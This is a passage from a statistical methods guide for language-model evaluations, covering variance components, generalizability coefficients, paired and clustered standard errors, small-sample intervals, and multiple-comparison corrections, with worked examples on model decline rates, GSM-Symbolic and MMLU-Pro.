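In the example without common scenario effects, A is 40 and B is 220. The best number of runs per scenario is about 7 if a scenario costs as much as ten rounds of runs, and about 2 if it costs as much as one round. With 4 of the 9 squared points common to all models, A rises to 173 and these numbers fall to roughly 4 and 1. Model calls often cost little compared with writing a scenario carefully, so several runs per scenario can be sensible.

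The easy way to get many scenarios is to have a language model write them, but 600 such scenarios might be 60 ideas in ten variants each. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of this kind of repetition by testing a single small model on GSM-Symbolic, which turns each template of a school mathematics problem into many versions. When Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from 100 different templates, the model's score had a standard deviation of 2.65 points. With ten versions from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.24 points. An ordinary standard error, which ignores the templates, was about the same in both cases, and the nominal 95% intervals for the ten-template draws contained the true score only 51% of the time.

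Drawing many tasks from a few sources does less harm when tasks from the same source differ more from one another. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, and the project explains about 3% of the variance in whether a typical system solves a task. Qiu estimates that 40 tasks from two projects provide about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random.

### Published variance shares

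Several groups have estimated how variance divides between models, prompts, items and runs. Haase and colleagues did so for the uses that models suggested for a plastic bottle, and *Same Text, Different Numbers* did so for the scores that models gave to the question-and-answer part of company earnings calls. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered benchmark questions without changing the correct answer, for example by adding typos or stray quotation marks or by paraphrasing. They then split the variance in each model's correctness into differences between questions and differences between versions of the same question. Messing decomposed the variance in MMLU scores and in the safety ratings that three "judge" models gave to other models' responses.

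| Study and outcome | Design | Shares of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Haase and colleagues, originality | 12 models × 10 prompts × 100 runs | Model 41%, prompt 36%, model × prompt 12%, runs 11% |
| Haase and colleagues, number of ideas | The same | Model 51%, prompt 4%, model × prompt 11%, runs 34% |
| *Same Text, Different Numbers*, mean of 13 measures | 7 models × 1,946 texts, one score each | Text 34%, model 33%, remainder 32% |
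| Romanou and colleagues, correctness | 8 models, one run per version | Version about 50% for most open-weight models and over 25% for commercial ones, question the rest |
| Messing, safety ratings | 141 responses × 5 prompts × 3 judges × 8 repeats | Judge 44%, response 21%, response × judge 17%, prompt × judge 12% |
| Messing, MMLU | 200 questions × 4 prompts × 3 models × 8 repeats | Question 80%, question × model 11%, model 7%, prompt 3% |

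The rows measure different things, so it isn't safe to plan a study from whichever row resembles it most. Haase and colleagues divide up the variance of a single response, whereas Messing divides up the variance of an overall mean, in which each component is divided by the number of units at its level. In Messing's form, the originality figures become 41/12 for the model, 36/10 for the prompt, 12/120 for their interaction and 11/12,000 for the runs. The prompt's share is then 51% and the model's 48%, while the runs' share drops from 11% to about 0.01%.

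This explains part of a large disagreement about MMLU. Romanou and colleagues attribute more than half of the variance on that benchmark to the version of the question, while Messing attributes less than 3% to the prompt. A rewording that changes 20 of a model's answers from right to wrong and 20 others from wrong to right adds a lot of variance to single answers but doesn't change the mean. Romanou and colleagues also ran each version only once, so their figure includes seed noise and they describe it as an upper bound.

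Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, also report noise at the level of single answers. They asked 12 models ten survey questions about values, and noise from seeds and wordings exceeded the spread between models in 49 of 117 model-question pairs. They add the standard deviations of the two noise sources, which they acknowledge overstates the noise. For independent sources the variances should be added, so standard deviations of 3 and 4 combine to 5 instead of 7. Averaging over their 30 wordings would also shrink wording noise as large as the spread between models to less than a fifth of that spread.

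The range of prompts matters just as much. Messing left out a fifth MMLU prompt that lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, because many replies to it broke off before giving one. Scoring those replies as wrong would have raised the prompt's share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%. In the plastic-bottle study, minor changes such as paraphrasing or typos barely changed originality. The prompt's large share came mainly from instructions such as one telling the model that it is the most creative person on the planet. So someone planning to use three paraphrases per scenario should not expect wordings to account for 36% of the variance.

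The shares of variance also depend on the outcome. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, the text accounts for 74% of the variance in sentiment scores, but only 4% when the models count specific terms and divide by the number of words. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 models rate transcripts of mathematics lessons and compared the ratings with how much the teachers' pupils learned. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15% of the variance in the error, which they defined as the squared difference between the rating and the learning gain. With this definition, a class with unusual gains tends to produce a large error whichever model rates it, and this alone lowers the model's share.

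The constructed experiment also needs the variance components of a change, whereas these studies decompose the variance of levels or errors. In the experiment, the six decline rates in the first condition have a variance of 44, while the six changes have a variance of 26.4.

Published shares of variance can look more exact than they are. Haase and colleagues give an interval of 35.8% to 37.1% for the share of variance in originality due to the prompt. Like their F tests, this interval includes only the variation between repeated runs as error, so it omits the uncertainty from the choice of models and prompts.

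### Relative order and absolute level

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed for psychological tests in the 1970s, turns variance components into two measures of reliability. Both compare the variance that researchers want to measure with that variance plus error. If the aim is to measure each model's change, the formulas are

G = V_model / (V_model + V_rest/S)

Φ = V_model / (V_model + V_scen/S + V_rest/S)

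The generalizability coefficient, G, applies to relative order, such as whether roughly the same models would show the largest changes on new scenarios. G omits V_scen because an effect common to all models doesn't change their order. The index of dependability, Φ, applies to absolute level, such as whether A2's change exceeds 10 points. Φ includes V_scen as error because an unusual set of scenarios can shift all the models together and push A2 over that threshold. In the constructed example, where 4 of the 9 squared points are common to all models, G is 21.4/26.4 = 0.81 and Φ is 21.4/30.4 = 0.70.

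*Same Text, Different Numbers* reports both coefficients with the roles reversed: the researchers want to measure the texts, and the models are a source of error. Averaged over seven models, sentiment has a G of 0.97 and a Φ of 0.95. For integrity, an aspect of company culture that the models rated, the values are 0.76 and 0.51. The integrity values differ so much because some models give higher scores than others across the board. Solving the two formulas shows that this accounts for about 58% of the variance, while the texts account for 13% and the remainder for 29%. Pairs of models agree poorly on integrity, with a mean rank correlation of 0.32. Averaging all seven still gives a fairly reliable ranking of the calls, but a different set of seven could give quite different scores.

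A researcher can also use G to project how many units a larger study would need. If the number of runs per cell stays constant, G/(1 − G) grows in proportion to the number of units averaged over. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) asked models how they regard 15 outcomes, such as shutdown or the loss of memory between conversations. Each model answered through five "instruments", prompt formats such as a forced choice between two outcomes or a direct question about how much of one is worth how much of another. G for a model's ranking of the outcomes was 0.348, so G/(1 − G) was 0.53. Reaching the customary target of 0.80 requires a ratio of 4, 7.5 times as large, which would take about 38 instruments.

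Hung's result is a reason for caution in studying what models accept or refuse, because the format of the question mattered more than the model's general attitude. Of the variance that distinguishes one model's preferences from another's, 87.6% was specific to a combination of model, instrument and outcome. However, the paper came out of a short research sprint, and the estimates depend on five models because three of the original eight gave too few usable answers for the main analysis.

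*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) shows how little five models can establish. It tested models on four safety benchmarks through four scaffolds, the software that surrounds a model and organizes its work. For the five models with complete data, G was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. The projection for eight scaffolds and 12 benchmarks is 0.51, but it could be far off in either direction because the starting estimate is so uncertain.

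G can also rise without any improvement in the measurement, for example when adding one very unusual model to the sample increases V_model while the errors stay the same size. The standard error of the effect in points is usually more informative for planning.

### From a pilot to a plan

Since the components don't transfer between studies, a researcher has to estimate them in a pilot. The pilot needs at least two units at every level. With only one run per wording, for example, the researcher can't separate differences between wordings from seed noise. A pilot with six models, 12 scenarios, two wordings, two seeds and both conditions requires 576 responses, 8% of the main experiment. The wordings should cover the range the main study will use. Messing notes that the recommendations depend on which prompts and judges the pilot includes.

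To estimate the main components, arrange the changes in a table with one row per model and one column per scenario, each entry being an average over wordings and seeds. Then calculate three "mean squares":

- MS_model is S times the variance of the row means.
- MS_scen is M times the variance of the column means.
- MS_rest is the sum of squared residuals divided by (M − 1)(S − 1), where a residual is the entry minus its row mean and column mean, plus the overall mean.

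The components follow by subtraction:

V_rest = MS_rest, V_scen = (MS_scen − MS_rest)/M, V_model = (MS_model − MS_rest)/S

In the constructed example with common scenario effects, the mean squares would be 1,056 for models, 1,160 for scenarios and 200 for the rest, which gives 21.4 for V_model and 160 for V_scen. Differences between wordings and between seeds within each entry give V_word and V_seed in the same way. A subtraction can give a negative result by chance, and analysts conventionally set it to zero, as *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) does. Such a zero means that the pilot could not detect the component, which may still be present.

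The components then go into the variance formula for each design the budget allows. Qiu tested such forecasts on the mathematics problems, using a pilot with problems derived from 15 original questions. Across 20 ways of choosing the pilot, the median forecast was that concentrating 100 problems on ten templates would multiply the standard deviation by 3.49, and the median factor measured on other questions was 3.52. Single pilots missed by up to 16%, which is accurate enough for choosing between designs. The forecast was this accurate only because Qiu allowed for draws from a limited pool of templates; the textbook design effect gave a factor of 2.77. For existing benchmarks, published results can replace the pilot. Results from ten earlier submissions to SWE-bench Verified predicted the factor for a typical new submission to within 3% when the tasks came from two or more projects, and results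 from three were nearly as accurate.

Costs should be counted in money or tokens (the units of text by which providers charge), not in responses. *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (2026), a study of systems that search for documents and then answer from them, compares three ways to spend the same budget. The first design has 446 questions with two searches each and one answer per search, the second has 298 questions with three searches each and one answer per search, and the third has 174 questions with two searches each and five answers per search. The third design produces 1,740 answers, almost twice as many as either alternative, from fewer than half as many searches.

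The most expensive design is rarely worth the cost. For the safety ratings, Messing projects that going from one prompt and one judge to three of each cuts the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full set of five prompts, three judges and eight repeats costs 120 times as much as one prompt and one judge, and cuts the standard error by only another 5%.

The plan should be final before the main run starts, because someone who watches the results come in can keep adding scenarios until the effect looks convincing. *Agentic RAG Evaluation* fixed its configurations, list of questions, main comparison and token budget in advance. An experiment on decline rates should also fix the mix of scenario types, such as tedious, harmful and abusive requests. In another of Qiu's tests, the excess variance disappeared once every draw had the same mix of subjects and difficulty levels. Pilot results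 may determine how many scenarios to use, but keeping only the scenarios in which the second condition had a large effect would exaggerate the average change. The reported standard error uses variance components estimated from the main data instead of the pilot's.

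## Compare two named models on shared scenarios

In the first condition of the constructed experiment, A1 declines 20% of the time and B2 declines 35%. To claim that B2 declines more often on scenarios of this kind, a researcher needs a standard error for the gap of 15 points. The two models are fixed effects, so the error comes only from scenarios, wordings and runs. (Comparing more than two models, or generalizing to others, takes further steps that come later.)

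### From 1,200 responses to 40 differences

The calculation has three steps:

1. For each model, average the 15 responses to a scenario (3 wordings with 5 seeds each) into one decline rate.
2. In each scenario, subtract A1's rate from B2's, which gives 40 differences.
3. Take the mean of the 40 differences, and divide their standard deviation by √40 to get its standard error.

If the 40 differences have a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error is 25/√40, or about 4 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 7 to 23 points. Seed and wording noise need no separate term, because any noise left in the scenario averages increases the spread of the differences and is therefore already included in their standard deviation.

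Treating the 600 responses per model as independent gives a much smaller standard error:

√(0.20 × 0.80/600 + 0.35 × 0.65/600) = 0.025

The estimated standard error is 2.5 points, which gives an interval for the gap from 10 to 20 points. If the true standard error is 4 points, intervals this narrow would contain the true gap only about 79% of the time.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, which some researchers do to remove seed noise. If a model's chance of answering each true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance between questions is 1/12, and the noise in a single answer adds 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At zero temperature the model always gives its likelier answer, so every score is 0 or 1. This removes the noise but raises the variance between questions to 1/4, so the total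 is unchanged and repeated runs can no longer reduce it. At the normal temperature, averaging many answers to each question brings the variance down towards 1/12.

### The paired formula and when pairing helps

Current practice for language models largely follows formulas that Miller took over from the social sciences in 2024. Let d_i be the difference between two models on question i, d̄ the mean difference and n the number of questions. The paired standard error is the one from step 3:

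SE_paired = √[ Σ(d_i − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ]

Someone who has only the two models' separate standard errors must use the unpaired version, √(SE_A² + SE_B²). The two versions are related as follows:

SE_paired = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

Here r is the correlation between the two models' scores across questions. Pairing helps when r is positive, meaning that the scenarios one model tends to decline are also the ones the other tends to decline. If the two standard errors are equal, pairing lowers the variance by the fraction r. (Miller's worked example puts the saving at a third for a correlation of 0.5, but its own inputs give a half. The slip carries over into a planning example, where the 969 questions it calls for should be about 727.)

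If runs on the same scenario in the constructed example have a correlation of 0.5, as in an earlier illustration, the standard errors of the two decline rates are 4.6 and 5.5 points. The unpaired formula then gives a standard error of 7.2 points for the gap and an interval from 1 to 29 points. The paired standard error of 4 points corresponds to an r of about 0.7.

Pooling all the responses distorts the interval in two ways. Treating repeated runs as independent narrows it, and ignoring the pairing widens it. In this example the first effect is larger, so the pooled interval is too narrow. If each model gave only one response per scenario, only the second effect would remain, and the interval would be too wide.

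Seed noise limits how much pairing can reduce the standard error, because it is unrelated between the two models and so lowers r, the correlation between their results. The correlation can also be negative, for instance if one model declines tedious tasks and the other declines harmful ones. The paired standard error is then larger than the unpaired one, but it is still the correct one.

### Clusters of scenarios

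When questions come in related groups, Miller replaces the paired formula with a clustered one:

SE_clustered = (1/n) × √[ Σ_c Σ_i Σ_j (d_ic − d̄)(d_jc − d̄) ]

Here, d_ic is the i-th difference in cluster c, and i and j both run over all members of that cluster. The same result comes from adding up each cluster's deviations from the overall mean, squaring each cluster's total, adding the squares, taking the square root and dividing by n.

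An analyst could apply this formula to the constructed data with scenarios as clusters, pairing each of B2's 600 responses with one of A1's on the same wording. Any pairing of seeds gives the same result because the formula uses only the scenario totals. The result is 3.90 points instead of 3.95 because this formula in effect divides by 40, while the paired formula divides by 39. Averaging within scenarios first is simpler and slightly better.

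The clustered formula is needed when the scenarios fall into groups. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error three times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, which has only three or four questions per passage, the clustered error was just 10% larger. If a language model writes 40 scenarios as variants of ten ideas, they form only ten clusters.

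Ten clusters are too few for the usual corrections to work well. Qiu tried resampling whole clusters, a method closely related to the clustered formula, on sets of 100 mathematics problems. The nominal 95% intervals contained a model's true score 97% of the time when the problems came from 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with ten. The intervals contained the true score 53% of the time for 40 programming tasks from two software projects, and never for tasks from a single project, because one project provides no information about how projects differ.

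Qiu corrects the ordinary standard error by estimating the correlation within clusters from a pilot and multiplying the error by the square root of the design effect. With ten templates, this raised the standard error from 3.4 points to 9.4, close to the true value of 9.2. On the concentrated designs, it restored coverage to between 93% and 98%. These figures are for one model's score. Comparing two models requires a pilot estimate of how strongly the differences between their scores are correlated within clusters, and that correlation may be lower.

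### Small scenario sets and extreme rates

An interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors assumes that the standard deviation is known and that the mean follows a normal distribution. When a researcher estimates the standard deviation from the same few scenarios, it may come out too small by chance. Student's t distribution allows for this by using a larger multiplier, 2.02 for 40 scenarios and 2.14 for 15. In the constructed example, the interval barely changes, from 7.3–22.7 to 7.0–23.0.

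Rates near 0 or 1 are a more serious problem. Suppose a model receives 40 scenarios once each and declines none. Its estimated standard error is √(0 × 1/40) = 0, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though a model with a true decline rate of 5% has a 13% chance of producing this result. With one decline in 40, the interval runs from −2% to 7%, which includes impossible negative rates.

The Wilson interval avoids both problems by calculating the standard error from each candidate rate p rather than from the observed rate. It contains every p for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of p. For zero declines in 40, the interval runs from 0% to 8.8%, and for one decline it runs from 0.4% to 12.9%.

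In *Position*, a paper from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova measured how much these problems matter in practice. They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 data sets for each rate at 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They then counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate, which is called its coverage. Nominal 95% intervals from the normal approximation had only 92.5% coverage with 100 questions, and less with fewer. The Wilson interval did well, as did a Bayesian interval that initially treats all rates as equally likely. When the simulated questions came in clusters or two models answered the same questions, intervals from Miller's formulas also had too little coverage when there were few questions, while the Bayesian intervals again did well.

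These simulations favour the Bayesian intervals somewhat, because their average coverage is correct by construction when the true rates come from the distribution that the Bayesian analysis assumes. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions and found a weaker but reassuring result: Bayesian coverage generally did not drop below that of the normal approximation.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested more methods under harsher conditions to choose the defaults for the evalstats software package. The simulations cover true rates from 2% to 98%, scores between 0 and 1 with many kinds of skewed distribution, and samples from real benchmark results. The table shows the coverage of nominal 95% intervals on the simulated data.

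| Interval for | Method | 15 items | 30 items | 100 items | Worst setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rate | Normal approximation | 69.1% | 80.3% | 91.3% | 16.6% |
| One rate | Bootstrap | 69.4% | 79.7% | 91.4% | 16.6% |
| One rate | Wilson | 95.6% | 95.9% | 94.6% | 90.8% |
| Paired difference, yes-or-no outcomes | Bootstrap | 62.9% | 76.4% | 88.6% | 1.0% |
| Paired difference, yes-or-no outcomes | Bayesian, from Bowyer and colleagues | 98.6% | 98.0% | 95.7% | 89.0% |
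| Paired difference, yes-or-no outcomes | Bonett–Price | 99.2% | 98.3% | 96.7% | 91.7% |
| Paired difference, fractional scores | Bootstrap | 91.7% | 93.5% | 94.5% | 82.3% |
| Paired difference, fractional scores | t | 94.9% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 86.7% |
| Paired difference, fractional scores | Logit-t | 95.1% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 86.7% |

The bootstrap draws new samples, with replacement, from the observed data and uses the spread of their means to measure uncertainty. If no response in the sample is a decline, none of the new samples will contain one, and the interval has zero width, just as the normal one does. Many researchers still consider the bootstrap safe because it doesn't assume a normal distribution. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items. One variant, which adds random noise to the resampled values, maintains its coverage for fractional scores,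 but its intervals are wider than necessary.

For yes-or-no outcomes, Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval, which is simple to compute by hand. Suppose A1 and B2 each respond once to 40 scenarios. Both decline 5 of them, B2 alone declines 9 and A1 alone declines 3, so the decline rates are again 35% and 20%. The method adds one to each of the two counts of disagreement and two to the number of scenarios:

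p₁ = (9 + 1)/42 = 0.238 and p₂ = (3 + 1)/42 = 0.095

The interval is p₁ − p₂ ± 1.96 × √[(p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²)/42], or −3 to 31 points. With one run per scenario, a 15-point gap is therefore compatible with no difference between the models.

With 15 runs per scenario, the differences are fractional. Arawjo's default for such data is the logit-t interval, which calculates a t interval on the scale of log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and converts it back so that the limits stay within the possible range. The ordinary t interval does almost equally well in the table, so the result of 7 to 23 points for A1 and B2 can stand. (The evalstats package also adapts the Wilson and Bonett–Price intervals to repeated runs, but Arawjo has not yet published a validation of these versions.)

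The package reports no statistics below 15 items. Arawjo describes this floor as only loosely informed by the simulations, so the uncertainty with 14 scenarios is not fundamentally different from the uncertainty with 15. The bigger problem with so few scenarios is that the interval is wide. If the 15-point gap came from 15 scenarios with the same standard deviation, the interval would run from 1 to 29 points.

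In both papers, "small sample" means a small number of questions or scenarios. With only 20 or 40 scenarios, a well-chosen interval accurately represents the uncertainty about how two particular models differ, but it doesn't compensate for having too few models. Entering the six models' changes in place of items doesn't solve this problem, because six is well below the minimum of 15.

None of these intervals corrects for mistakes in coding the responses. If another language model codes the replies and counts B2's apologetic acceptances as declines, part of the gap comes from the grader. This can happen even when the grader agrees closely with human raters. In Arawjo's simulations with five-point ratings, false positives were most frequent when agreement on common measures was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers usually call almost perfect. Arawjo recommends having people label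 a random subset of the responses and using those labels to estimate and remove the grader's bias.

### The GSM-Symbolic re-analysis

The same pairing works when one model answers two sets of questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues built GSM-Symbolic, the source of Qiu's mathematics problems, by turning 100 problems from an older benchmark into templates and filling each one with new names and numbers 50 times. They tested 25 models on the originals and the 5,000 variants, found that the models tended to do worse on the variants, and concluded that the models lack genuine reasoning ability.

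That conclusion concerns problems in general, so the 100 templates should count as a sample of them. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* repeats the test on 20 of the models, all freely downloadable and with at most 27 billion parameters. For each model, it fits a logistic regression that predicts the log-odds of a correct answer from whether the problem is an original or a variant. A random intercept gives each template its own difficulty, which pairs each original with its variants.

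The regression assumes that the switch to variants changes the odds equally in every template. To avoid relying on this, the researchers redrew the 100 templates with replacement 2,000 times and refitted the regression each time. If some templates show a large drop and others none, the results vary more between redraws and the interval widens. Their first analysis, without redrawing, had found significant changes in two more models.

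| Model | Originals correct | Variants correct | Change in points | p | p corrected for 20 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | −20.3 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 87.0% | 79.4% | −7.6 | 0.013 | 0.250 |
| gemma-2-9b | 69.0% | 61.1% | −7.9 | 0.024 | 0.432 |
| Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 77.0% | 69.9% | −7.1 | 0.078 | 0.864 |
| gemma-7b | 48.0% | 47.7% | −0.3 | 0.954 | 1.000 |

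Eight of the 20 models show a significant drop when each is tested alone. After a correction for running 20 tests, only phi-2 does. (The p-values come from a bootstrap over 100 templates. Since bootstraps tend to be overconfident at that size, even eight may be slightly too many.)

The other 12 models may well have a real drop too. For gemma-2-9b, a change of 7.9 points with a p-value of 0.024 implies a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the design would reach 80% power only for a drop of about 10 points or more. More variants would hardly help, because the originals mainly limit the precision, and each template has just one.

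Of the 20 models, 19 scored lower on the variants, and the average drop over all 20 was 5.3 points. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because all the models answered the same 100 originals. If those happen to be a little easier than other problems from the same templates, every model will tend to score lower on the variants. The re-analysis found one such difference: the variants contain larger numbers. Adjusting for the size of the numbers made the drop non-significant in four of the eight models. However, the published test of the difference in numbers treats every number in the texts as independent, so its p-value of less than 0.001 is probably too small.

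The researchers also gave the eight models four other prompt formats, and for five of the models the drop was no longer significant under any of these formats. A loss of significance alone is weak evidence that the wording matters. For gemma-2-9b, one rewording reduced the drop only from 7.9 points to 5.5, but that was enough to push the p-value above 0.05. To show that the wording matters, the researchers would have to test the difference between the two drops directly, again template by template.

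Further tests support the claim about phi-2 but change its interpretation. When the researchers reworded the worked examples in the prompt, phi-2 still scored 8 points lower on the variants than on the originals in one format and 17 points lower in another. When they asked it to write a short program that computes the answer, it scored 4 points higher on the variants in one format and 2 points lower in the other, and neither difference was significant. Phi-2 could apparently still work out how to solve the variants, and its difficulty seems to have been arithmetic with larger numbers.

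## Compare several models without inflating false positives

In the GSM-Symbolic re-analysis, eight of 20 models showed a significant drop before the researchers corrected for running 20 tests, and only one did afterwards. Comparing far fewer models can still require many tests, because M models form M(M − 1)/2 pairs. Six models give 15 pairs and nine give 36. Testing six models on five behaviours takes 30 tests. If no effect is real and each test has a 5% false positive rate, 30 × 0.05 = 1.5 tests will come out significant on average.

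Corrections for multiple testing limit one of two error rates. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests, called the family. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the significant results, counted as zero when nothing is significant.

If 15 tests of true null hypotheses were independent, the chance of at least one false positive (the family-wise error rate) would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. But pairwise comparisons overlap. A1 appears in five of the 15 pairs, so one unlucky set of answers from A1 can produce several false positives at once. For six equally precise models, this overlap lowers the family-wise error rate to about 37%. The expected number of false positives is 0.75 with or without the overlap.

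### Six models on MMLU-Pro

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) measured the effect of correction in a simulation and on real results. It is a single-author preprint from August 2026, but its tables are detailed enough for readers to check much of the arithmetic.

In each of the simulation's 2,000 runs, four equally good models answered the same 400 questions. At least one of the six uncorrected pairwise tests was significant in 19.2% of runs. A Bonferroni correction reduced this to 4.2%. A repeated-measures ANOVA, a single test of whether all four models are equal, gave a false positive in 5.2% of runs.

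Six independent tests would have had a 26.5% chance of producing at least one false positive. Mandujano Reyes links the lower figure to the correlation of 0.5 that the simulation builds into the models' scores. That correlation cancels when one score is subtracted from another, so it can't explain the difference. The overlap between pairs is enough to explain it. For four models, theory gives 20% whatever the correlation, as long as it is the same for every pair.

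The real data come from six openly available models with about 7 billion parameters, which answered 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that covers 14 subjects. Their accuracy ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. In tests that paired the models' answers by question, five of the 15 pairwise differences were significant before correction and three after. The table shows the six smallest p-values and their cutoffs under three procedures. The other nine p-values range from 0.084 to 0.921.

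| Pair, better model first | Gap in points | p | Bonferroni cutoff | Holm cutoff | Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral v0.1, Mistral Instruct v0.1 | 5.34 | < 0.001 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| Mistral Instruct v0.2, Mistral Instruct v0.1 | 4.01 | 0.001 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 | 0.0067 |
| Mistral v0.1, Yi | 3.81 | 0.003 | 0.0033 | 0.0038 | 0.0100 |
| Mistral v0.1, Qwen1.5 | 3.67 | 0.009 | 0.0033 | 0.0042 | 0.0133 |
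| Yi Chat, Mistral Instruct v0.1 | 3.34 | 0.010 | 0.0033 | 0.0045 | 0.0167 |
| Mistral Instruct v0.2, Yi | 2.47 | 0.051 | 0.0033 | 0.0050 | 0.0200 |

### Four corrections on one list

**Bonferroni** divides 0.05 by the number of tests, here 15, to get a cutoff of 0.0033 for every p-value, and three pairs pass. The method works however the tests are correlated, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. In the constructed example, the 15-point gap between A1 and B2 has a p-value of about 0.0005. It would remain significant even if a researcher had picked it out after looking at all 15 pairs, since 15 × 0.0005 is below 0.01.

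**Holm** starts with Bonferroni's cutoff for the smallest p-value. If that test is significant, at most 14 null hypotheses can still be true, so the next cutoff is 0.05/14, then 0.05/13, and so on until a test fails. The fourth p-value, 0.009, is above its cutoff of 0.05/12 (0.0042), so Holm also finds three significant pairs. Holm never finds fewer significant results than Bonferroni and gives the same guarantee, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni for p-values.

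Software often reports Holm-adjusted p-values, which can be identical for several comparisons even when the raw p-values differ. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, compared nine models' published MMLU scores and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. All three have the same adjusted p-value, 0.065. Holm's method goes from the smallest p-value to the largest, multiplies each by the number of tests still left, and raises any result that is below the previous adjusted value to match it. If these were the last three of the 36 tests, the smallest of their raw p-values was about 0.022, and the other two were raised to its adjusted value.

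**Tukey's method** uses the gaps between models instead of the p-values. If all six models were equal, the gap between the best and worst scores would exceed 2.85 standard errors of a difference only 5% of the time in large samples, so any pair with a larger gap counts as significant. The method uses one common standard error for all pairs, here 1.30 points, which makes the cutoff 3.71 points. The first three gaps exceed the cutoff, and the fourth, at 3.67 points, falls just below it.

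**Benjamini–Hochberg** controls the false discovery rate. It compares the i-th smallest p-value with a cutoff of i × 0.05/15, finds the largest p-value that is below its cutoff, and declares that test and every test with a smaller p-value significant. Here that is the fifth p-value, 0.010, which is below its cutoff of 0.0167, so five pairs pass. The original proof assumes independent tests, and later work extended it to some kinds of correlation.

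The weaker guarantee, control of the false discovery rate, suits a search for effects worth following up, where a few false leads do little harm, better than it suits a ranking. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark of accounting tasks, applied Benjamini–Hochberg to 36 pairs of models, found 34 significant differences, and called the ordering reliable except between two pairs of neighbours. A false discovery rate of 5% among 34 results allows for one or two errors on average, but an ordering is correct only if every comparison in it is correct. Most of the 34 have adjusted p-values below 0.01, so the doubt mainly concerns three differences of less than 4 points that narrowly reached significance.

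### The mixed model and the borderline pair

Mandujano Reyes also analysed the MMLU-Pro data with a mixed model. In this model, each score is the sum of an overall mean, a fixed effect for the language model, a random effect for the subject, a random effect for the question within its subject, and a residual.

The first version of the mixed model left out the question effect, and the standard error of a gap was 1.57 points, about what an unpaired comparison would give. Adding the question effect reduced it to 1.30, close to the typical paired value of 1.28. The subject effect alone doesn't help because every language model answers the same questions in every subject. A hard subject lowers all six scores equally and cancels out of the gaps, with or without a term for it. But questions within a subject also differ in difficulty, and without a question effect, those differences end up in the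 residual. The standard error of a gap is √(2 × residual variance/1,497), and adding the question effect lowers the residual variance from 0.1834 to 0.1265. These values give the two standard errors above.

Even in the full version, the subject effect doesn't change the comparisons between language models. The overall test gives F = 4.45, exactly as in an ANOVA that ignores subjects. This undermines the preprint's advice to fit such a model instead of calculating clustered standard errors. If one language model is better at law and another at physics, the differences between their scores are correlated within subjects. The mixed model would need a random effect for each combination of language model and subject to account for this. Leaving that effect out matters only for claims about new subjects or new reading passages, where it can make the standard error too small.

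The 3.81-point gap between Mistral v0.1 and Yi is significant under Bonferroni in the paired test but not in the mixed model. Its p-value is just under the 0.0033 cutoff in the first and 0.0034 in the second. The mixed model uses a standard error of 1.30 points for every pair, while this pair's own is 1.27. Mandujano Reyes presents this as a ranking claim that depends on a choice between two defensible procedures. However, the mixed-model result fails only under Bonferroni. It passes Holm's third cutoff of 0.0038, and the Tukey-adjusted p-value is 0.040.

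More data would settle the matter better than either analysis. The study used about an eighth of the benchmark's 12,032 questions, but the published predictions cover all of them. Using the full set would shrink the standard error to roughly 0.5 points.

### What a significant omnibus test protects

An omnibus test checks a single null hypothesis, that all the models are equal. Mandujano Reyes recommends running one before any pairwise comparison and then using corrected pairwise tests. Skipping the correction after a significant omnibus test, a procedure called Fisher's protected least significant difference, is safe only in special cases. Some researchers skip it because they reason that the omnibus test has already shown that the differences are real.

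Suppose five models all decline 20% of the time and a sixth declines 60%. With enough data, the omnibus test will almost always be significant, as it should be. The researcher then tests all 15 pairs at the 5% level. Ten of these pairs are among the five equal models, so any significant difference there is a false positive. The chance of at least one such false positive is about 29%. The omnibus test doesn't protect against this because the sixth model makes it significant whether or not the other five differ.

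Hayter showed in 1986 that 29% is also the worst case for six groups, according to the University of Queensland's *Multiple Comparisons*. The textbook compares this with 54% for independent tests, but overlapping pairs have a rate of only 37% without any protection, so the omnibus test helps less than that comparison suggests. The underlying problem is that the procedure controls the family-wise error rate only if no treatments differ, as the statistician Hans-Peter Piepho notes in a mailing-list reply archived by East Carolina University.

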